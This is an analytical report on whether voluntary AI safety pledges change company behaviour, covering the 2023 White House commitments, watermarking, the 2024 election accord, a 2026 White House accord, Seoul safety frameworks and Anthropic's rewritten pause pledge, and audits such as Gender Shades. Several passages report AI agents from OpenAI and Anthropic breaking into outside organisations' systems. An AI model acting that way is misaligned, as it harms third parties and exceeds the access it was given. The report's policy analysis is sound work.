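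But the scores don't show whether the commitments changed anything. Bommasani told MIT Technology Review it was unclear whether the companies would have taken these measures anyway. They may well have taken some of them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month they signed, so they had presumably been planning it already. Any lab selling a powerful model also has its own reasons to test it for embarrassing failures.

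A fair test of whether the promises changed companies' practices would compare changes at each company after it signed with changes at similar companies that didn't sign, such as xAI and Mistral. Wang and colleagues scored only companies among the 16 signatories, and only at one date, so their results can't show whether the promises had an effect. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did and whether it differed from what they would have done otherwise. Companies would have an incentive to overstate the difference, but even a list of new measures with start dates would help.

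### Watermarks in documents and in pictures

Watermarking allows a more direct check, because an outsider can generate a picture and look for the mark. The two main kinds of mark are invisible watermarks and metadata. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect. Metadata is information attached to the file, such as Content Credentials, which record how someone made and edited it. Metadata can hold more detail, but it is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot or an app converts the file.

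Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon to questions from the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, wrote that Amazon's Nova models add invisible watermarks to images and video as they generate them, and that its image model also adds metadata. Both are default safeguards. Google's reply, published in the same file, describes extending its SynthID watermarks to text and video from the Gemini app and website. A deployer would need to know whether the watermarks also cover text and video from the API.

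Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act*, examined 50 of the most widely used image-generation systems and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. This does not contradict the 83.9% average among signatories that make image or audio models, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked at what eight companies had published about their policies and tools, while Rijsbosch and co-authors looked at a much wider range of products. Many popular image generators, including Midjourney, come from companies that never signed the White House commitments.

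A promised safeguard can also be lost between the developer and the user. For example, a greeting-card app might get its pictures from a large provider's API. The provider attaches metadata to every picture, as promised, but the app shrinks the pictures and saves them in another format, which deletes the metadata. A study of the provider's documents would give it full credit, even though a test of the app would find no label. An invisible watermark is more likely to survive, but outsiders can check for it only if the provider offers a detector. If the developer of an open-weight model adds the watermark in a separate final step, users can delete that step.

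This makes watermarks a better target than most of the 2023 promises. Campaigners can ask for a watermark that survives ordinary editing and a public tool that detects it, then test both the provider's own products and those built by deployers.

### The 2024 election accord

Companies made another set of promises at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, a year when more than 60 countries were due to hold elections. The signatories agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). Twenty companies signed at first, according to the Brennan Center (2024), which called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". The total later rose to 27 (Munich Security Conference, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*).

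These companies also made eight commitments: to build tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive content on their platforms, respond to it, work with each other, publish their policies, consult civil society and educate the public. The companies were model developers, social media platforms and other technology firms, including the chip designer Arm.

A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had reported in their answers to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, their updates on the accord's website and their replies to the Brennan Center's own questions. Eighty-five per cent had given Warner some information, but fewer than half had posted an update on the website, and only 12 of the 27 replied to the Brennan Center. Across the three opportunities, the companies that reported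 addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments, even though transparency was one of them.

The replies also varied in quality. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no particular measure. Amazon, which had signed both the White House commitments and the election accord, sent the Brennan Center a reply that discussed its general work on AI safety and did not mention elections. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded on all three occasions.

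As with the White House study, these ratings measured disclosure. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers accepted the companies' claims without checking them independently. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings came from companies that had submitted no report. For public education, Google got partial credit when its website update mentioned support for media literacy. It got full credit when it gave Warner details, including €25 million in funding, though its work may have been the same in both cases.

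The Brennan Center handled promises that didn't apply to a company better than Wang and colleagues did. It marked them "not applicable", so Arm was neither credited nor penalized for having no social network from which to remove deepfakes.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. The accord may have helped, or the threat may have been smaller than people feared that year. The companies' reports don't show which, partly because the accord set no common measures of progress and gave outsiders no way to audit the claims. For future accords, the Brennan Center suggests that signatories pay into a shared fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society. The arrangement would still be voluntary, but companies could no longer pass on the strength of their own reports alone.

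### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House did include outside auditors in its next major agreement with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signing came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

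The one-page accord sets out four steps for each company:

1. Monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical threats, and make sure they don't break into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
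4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditors.

This improves on the 2023 text by specifying who should check the company's work and whom they should tell. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or set a single testing method. Two companies could both pass an audit after very different tests. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish the results. Anyone repeating Wang and colleagues' study on this accord would depend even more on what the companies chose to disclose.

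The accord also does little to address concerns about products such as talking toys and homework apps. The risks it names are severe ones, and none of its four steps deals with content filters or with what deployers' customers see. Microsoft and Amazon, two important API providers, didn't sign, and neither did Palantir. All three companies had signed the 2023 commitments, and Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting.

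Trump called the four-point AI accord he signed with industry leaders "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking it. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear its controls are. The accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open turning the steps into law later.

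The administration did at least follow up in October, when Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. After its first meeting, Clayton said the group had set out a "protocol and path" for ensuring that companies implemented the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). He was also considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Such a requirement would go beyond anything the companies had signed.

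On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the signatories and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" for a board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

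Two months after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable. Its first deadline was four weeks away, on 1 January, by which date each company must have an auditor. The 2023 commitments had no such deadlines. Whether the auditors find anything wrong, and whether the public hears about it, will depend on the terms the companies negotiate with them.

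## Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

The White House accord of 2026 calls for auditors and internal controls, but it doesn't set out when a company should stop work on a dangerous model. More than two years earlier, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies had each promised to publish a safety framework and not to build or release a model they couldn't make safe enough. Most of the sixteen published a framework. According to a panel of outside reviewers, four of the biggest developers have since weakened their promises to stop.

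### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They included Chinese, Korean and Emirati companies, as well as xAI and Mistral, neither of which had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

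The full text, copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In shortened form, each company promised to:

1. Set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them.
2. Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds.
3. Decide in advance what it would do if a model reached one, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
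4. Publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The companies kept a lot of discretion. Each one sets its own thresholds, takes advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has exceeded the thresholds. It can withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do it more harm than the public benefit justifies. It can also change its approach if it explains the change publicly. But the promise not to develop or deploy had no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead.

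Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but told the UK government that regulation would have to accompany it. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said it was vital to agree internationally on "red lines" that developers should not cross without adequate safeguards.

Like the 2026 accord, these commitments focus on severe risks, such as help with building weapons. But Anthropic's framework has led the company to switch on a default safeguard for every customer.

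### From a capability test to a decision

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May 2025 to February 2026, shows in detail how a framework is supposed to work. Suppose Anthropic had just trained a new model and wanted to know whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The policy set out these steps:

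1. **Decide whether the model needs full testing.** It did if it was at least four times ahead of the last fully tested model in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. It also did if six months of other improvements had built up.
2. **Test what the model can do.** Staff had to work out how an attacker might use it and then try to get the most dangerous help they could. They tested versions without trained refusals, because an attacker might get past those refusals or steal the model.
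3. **Compare the results with the threshold.** The relevant one, called CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
4. **Put the required safeguards in place.** A model at that threshold needed protections known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One set had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The other had to protect the model's weights from most thieves, including criminal hackers and terrorist groups.
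5. **Decide.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, read reports on the tests and safeguards and made the final decision. If they chose to go ahead, they told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before doing so.

The third step put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release the model. If staff couldn't show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, Anthropic had to apply more protection, as though the model had already reached it.

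If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If that wasn't possible, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It also promised not to train any model of equal or greater ability until the security protections were in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

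The promise to stop training applied only until the weights were protected from theft. After that, training could continue even if the safeguards against misuse weren't ready.

The policy does seem to have produced a default safeguard. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for ASL-3 that included classifiers to check prompts and answers in real time in its chatbot and API. Its weapons filter, which now runs by default on API requests, fits that plan closely. The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to document how a model would meet the standard on a partner's platform, where safeguards might differ. A deployer that buys Claude through a cloud company may therefore benefit from this documentation without having read it.

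In a review published with the October 2024 update, Anthropic reported lapses in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The extension may have led to better tests, but it also shows how easily a company can resolve a breach of its own rule by changing the rule.

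In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

### Who published a framework

Soon after the February 2025 deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. The table adds the companies that joined later and METR's list from December 2025.

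| Signatories | Soon after the February 2025 deadline | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Framework | Framework |
| xAI | Draft framework | Framework |
| Nvidia | None | Framework |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | Summary of existing practices |
| Samsung | Framework for AI on devices | Framework for AI on devices |
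| 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | None |

Nvidia published its framework late, and xAI replaced its draft with a finished version. The other eight companies without a full framework had made no visible progress by December 2025, when METR listed them as it had at the start of the year. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

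The Seoul summit didn't prompt all of the frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before it, in 2023. But Meta's first framework and a revision of Google DeepMind's came out around the deadline, which suggests that the deadline affected at least the timing. The set date and short list of companies also made the promise easy to check, unlike most of the White House commitments.

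The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test than METR did for its list. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten of the original sixteen companies had failed to publicly fulfil every part of the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). METR had found frameworks from ten of the sixteen, so at least four companies must have published one that the watchdog considered incomplete. Meta and xAI were among those that fell short. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

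### What the frameworks left out

The Seoul text committed companies to stop both development and deployment if they couldn't control a model's risks. METR compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 and found that nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had neither. Three frameworks, from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, didn't set capability thresholds, although thresholds were central to the promise.

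The distinction between halting deployment and halting development matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. Thieves may steal it, or staff may give it internal tasks that it handles badly. Amazon and xAI had conditions for withholding a release but none for halting development.

Even the clauses that exist can be hard to apply. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient. xAI's framework lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", so it could arguably skip a protection that cost too much. Anthropic's 2025 policy was more detailed than most, but it did not specify how long outside attackers should test the safeguards or what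 result would count as a failure.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks, and the median score was about 18%. The report attributes the low scores to vague commitments, which make it difficult to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A company could triple the median score, to 54%, by adopting every leading practice already found among its peers, which is fairly encouraging.

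As with the White House scores, a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, but outsiders can't hold it to a practice it never promised to follow.

### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge

Anthropic's retreat is the easiest to trace, because the company keeps every version of its policy online. Under the 2023 version, a system of safety levels would require Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The 2025 version still included a promise to stop.

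On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

The promise to delay now depends on competitors. It also applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubled in speed for reasons that probably included automated research. Suppose Anthropic had built such a model but couldn't make a strong argument that it was safe. The appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its February version, leads to different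 results depending on the competition:

- If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would delay development and deployment. It could resume once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
- If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, could show that catastrophic risks were contained, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good.
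- If even one close competitor had weak protections, neither promise would apply, and Anthropic could go ahead.

A pause pledge would matter most in the third situation, since commercial pressure to continue would be strong and the industry's safety would already be poor. Anthropic could still choose to stop, but any company can do that without a policy. Version 3.1, released in April, stated explicitly that Anthropic had this choice, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

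Anthropic also changed its policy on protecting models from theft, though this drew less notice. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI development would have required, at a minimum, security capable of stopping theft by a hostile state. The 2026 policy lists security at roughly that level among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, but the plan doesn't require it to solve the problem before going ahead.

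Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise, the promise to pause, but kept the weapons filter, a default safeguard that the framework had already produced. It still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the originals, whatever its competitors do. One likely reason for the difference is that filtering a narrow range of requests is much less of a burden than going months without a new model.

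Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains why it believes their benefits justify their risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals would create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Since April, the trust has also been able to order an outside review. Otherwise, Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. These rules should make a decision to continue more visible, but they don't prevent it.

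Anthropic has kept changing the policy. In July 2026, it clarified that a model wouldn't cross the research threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. This makes the promises to delay less likely ever to apply. Version 3.4 was still the latest on METR's *Published company policies* in November 2026.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

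Google DeepMind's pledge was already conditional in February 2025. Its framework from that month described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul commitments, to which the framework responded, contained no such exception.

The OpenAI framework that METR examined in December 2025 set two danger levels. OpenAI would not release a model that reached "High" until it had sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model that reached "Critical" needed safeguards even during development. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But Meta's thresholds depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Taken literally, this wording could exempt a dangerous Meta model if a competitor's model already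 offered the same help.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited conditions tied to their competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute also wanted OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

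Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Readers may therefore want to discount the panel's harsher language, but they can check its claims about Anthropic themselves by comparing the company's 2025 and 2026 policies.

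The phrase "moving goalpost" implies that the companies changed the rules because they were about to break them. There is suggestive evidence of this at Anthropic, which rewrote its policy two weeks after admitting that it was finding it harder to rule out having crossed one of its research thresholds. But crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause if Anthropic had the required security and could explain how it was controlling the risks. The next threshold, which required protection against theft by states, would have been a harder test.

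Mistral, which has no framework, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers. It argued that businesses using its models can add the controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in secret what is safe. That is a reasonable argument against uniform filters, but it doesn't explain why Mistral failed to publish the framework it promised in Seoul. An open-weight developer arguably needs a framework more than a closed one does, because it can't recall a model after release. Anthropic noted in 2025 that it might be difficult or impossible for models with downloadable weights to pass its misuse tests.

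### Would pausing alone make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

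Anthropic's other explanations were more commercial. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reports.

The safety argument depends on how much one developer's pause would increase the risk from the others. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5.9%. If one developer stops and the other two become no more dangerous, the total falls to about 4%. The pause would increase the total risk only if the other two developers' individual risks rose above about 3%.

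With ten developers, a rise from 2% to about 2.2% among the other nine would cancel the benefit. So Anthropic's argument is stronger when there are more developers, or when the company that pauses was safer than average. It is weaker if the leading developer's releases push the others to move faster, because a pause would then reduce their risks too. Anthropic doesn't estimate the size of either effect in its policy, and outsiders would struggle to do so.

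Critics also object to how the promise changed. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic could have made its original commitment conditional on other companies' policies if that was what it meant. The commenter considered the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one a massive change. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism, since it says its earlier policy applied regardless of what other developers did. Employees, customers and officials may have trusted the company more because of the original promise, and they can reasonably wonder how long the new ones will last.

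Conditional promises can still work if companies can check what their competitors are doing. Otherwise, two developers that have each promised to stop if the other does can both keep going while they wait for proof. Anthropic's conditions require clear or strong evidence about competitors' models, some of which haven't been released. The company concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which scenario applies. The 2026 policy therefore generally lets Anthropic continue when in doubt, whereas the 2025 policy required it to assume that a model was dangerous if testing couldn't rule that out.

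The new approach is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic has explained its changes at length. But the text also commits them not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, and it doesn't mention competitors. A company that goes ahead with such a model because a rival is less careful would be breaking that promise, even if its reasons were good.

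### The pauses of 2026

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each publicly endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. But they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once on identical terms that everyone could verify. The proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

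OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless suspended some of their training later that year, after their agents had broken into outside systems. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. These decisions, made without a worldwide agreement, undercut the claim that slowing down alone would hurt a company too much. They don't refute it, because suspending part of a training programme hurts a company much less than the open-ended halt that the old pledges could have required.

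The order of events suggests that the break-ins triggered the training pauses. A pause triggered by a framework would normally follow a test showing that a model had reached a threshold, and then a finding that the required safeguards were missing. Anthropic's policy at the time promised a delay only for models that could automate AI research, and only under certain competitive conditions. Suspending training because agents had attacked other organisations' systems fell under the general freedom to pause that Anthropic had set out in April.

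The frameworks may still have helped. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised to develop procedures for pausing training and to run exercises to prepare staff. A company that has rehearsed a pause can probably carry one out faster. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is also what its framework was designed to produce, since OpenAI had promised not to release a model at the "High" level until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. But executives worried about another break-in, lawsuits or angry customers would have had reason to hold the model back even without a framework.

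The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate from the effect of the incidents themselves, because the break-ins harmed other organisations and gave critics specific examples to cite. A company that pauses after such an incident may be trying to fix the problem, reassure the public, head off regulation, or all three. Comparing these incidents with similar failures that stayed inside a company would help, but outsiders rarely hear about those.

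Government intervention had a much clearer effect in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos system with added safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that within days the US Commerce Department, citing national security, used export-control rules to order the company to suspend it. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic's own process had not led it to stop, because the company had judged Fable 5 safe enough to release.

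Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a training pause could end only once the company had the required security in place and had shown that it was sufficient. The 2026 policy sets no such condition for pauses that Anthropic chooses to make outside its competitor scenarios, so the company can resume when it thinks it is ready. When a company announces a pause, campaigners could ask it to publish a list of the fixes it is waiting for and to let a third-party evaluator confirm them before training restarts.

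## Audits and scorecards: does naming a company change it?

A third-party evaluator doesn't always need a company's cooperation. When a company sells access to its model through an API, anyone can buy it, test the model and publish the results. The closest thing to a controlled test of whether this changes what companies do involved facial analysis systems, several years before most people had used a chatbot.

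### Gender Shades and the retest

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested APIs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Older test sets showed mostly light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments, 46% of them with darker skin. They calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

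The breakdown mattered because the overall figures looked respectable. IBM's API classified 87.9% of the faces correctly, but it misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and only 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men.

The researchers borrowed their disclosure procedure from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer before telling the public. They sent the paper, without the company names, to the three companies on 19 December 2017. The New York Times named the companies on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the full results at a conference two weeks later. By then IBM had results for an updated API, which the lead author also presented.

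IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested all three on the same photographs in August 2018 and added APIs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The table shows the groups with the highest and lowest error rates in the retest.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, May 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
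|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.72 to 8.3 points, so the companies had not simply traded one group's errors for another's. Because the fix was in the API, every app that moved to the new version got it, whether or not the app's developer knew about the study.

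IBM had also tested its API on its own copy of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. The retest counted every answer and found an error rate of 16.97%.

### How much the comparison proves

Amazon's 31.37% and Kairos's 22.50% both fall within the range of the three named companies before the audit, which is roughly what one would expect if naming had made the difference. IBM and Microsoft also referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. This is unusually direct evidence, since companies rarely credit their critics.

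The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They may have started out much worse and improved just as fast as the named companies, in which case naming would explain little. A fair test would compare the changes in the two groups, but the change at Amazon and Kairos is unknown.

The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random. They picked Microsoft and IBM partly for their large market shares, and Face++ to see whether an Asian system would perform differently. They added Amazon to the retest because it was promoting its system to police forces, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. Both added companies were under some pressure, since Kairos had read the criticism and the American Civil Liberties Union had separately audited Amazon's system.

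The comparison also covered only five companies. If naming had no effect and the three named companies had been chosen at random, they would still have had the three lowest error rates one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three companies from five. IBM's result is not far from Kairos's, so much of the contrast depends on Microsoft and Face++.

Finally, the audit measured only one task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on a different task, judging whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. These results don't show that the earlier fixes failed, but a company can improve its publicized score without fixing related problems.

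The study probably at least sped up the fixes. It is less clear whether the same method would work as well for default safeguards, because the companies in Gender Shades had an easy choice. The fix made their products more accurate, and they seem to have achieved it largely by using more varied training data. A stricter content filter blocks some things that paying customers want, so a provider has more reason to accept bad publicity.

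### A report card for nine developers

Most scorecards of AI developers cover a company's safety practices as a whole. The Future of Life Institute has graded companies this way since November 2024, and its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index was the fourth edition. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

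Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They used absolute standards, so every company could have got an A. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
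| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Only Meta's grade rose, while four companies' grades fell. Some of that may be due to changes in the index. The institute had added two indicators, on serious safety incidents and on military use, and one new reviewer had joined the panel. The drop at OpenAI may also be tiny, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. (One passage of the report still gives it a C+.)

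The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Answering gives reviewers more evidence to credit, but companies with good practices also have more reason to answer, and readers can't separate these two effects using the grades.

The reviewers also found gaps at even the best-graded companies. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index. Such a trial compares people with and without the model's help to see whether it makes them better at something dangerous. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI, the only company to explain how its outside tests related to internal use, said that outside testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

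### Stanford's transparency scores rose, then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is narrower in scope. It scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from their training data to how they enforce their usage policies. One indicator covers whether the developer discloses the name of its web crawler, the software that collects pages for training, and how a website can opt out. According to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, Mistral scored zero on this indicator. It had published details of a bot that opens web pages when users of its chatbot ask a question, but nothing on crawling for training data.

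In the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, ten companies averaged 37 out of 100. The top scores ranged from 47 to 54 and weren't "worth crowing about", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. By May 2024, the average had risen to 58 across 14 companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it fell to about 41 across 13 companies in December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

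Companies changed less than the fall in the average score suggests. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, still nine points below the 2024 average.

But some companies did become less open. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven went down, including OpenAI by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. A harder test can't explain why AI21 Labs, which scored well overall, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

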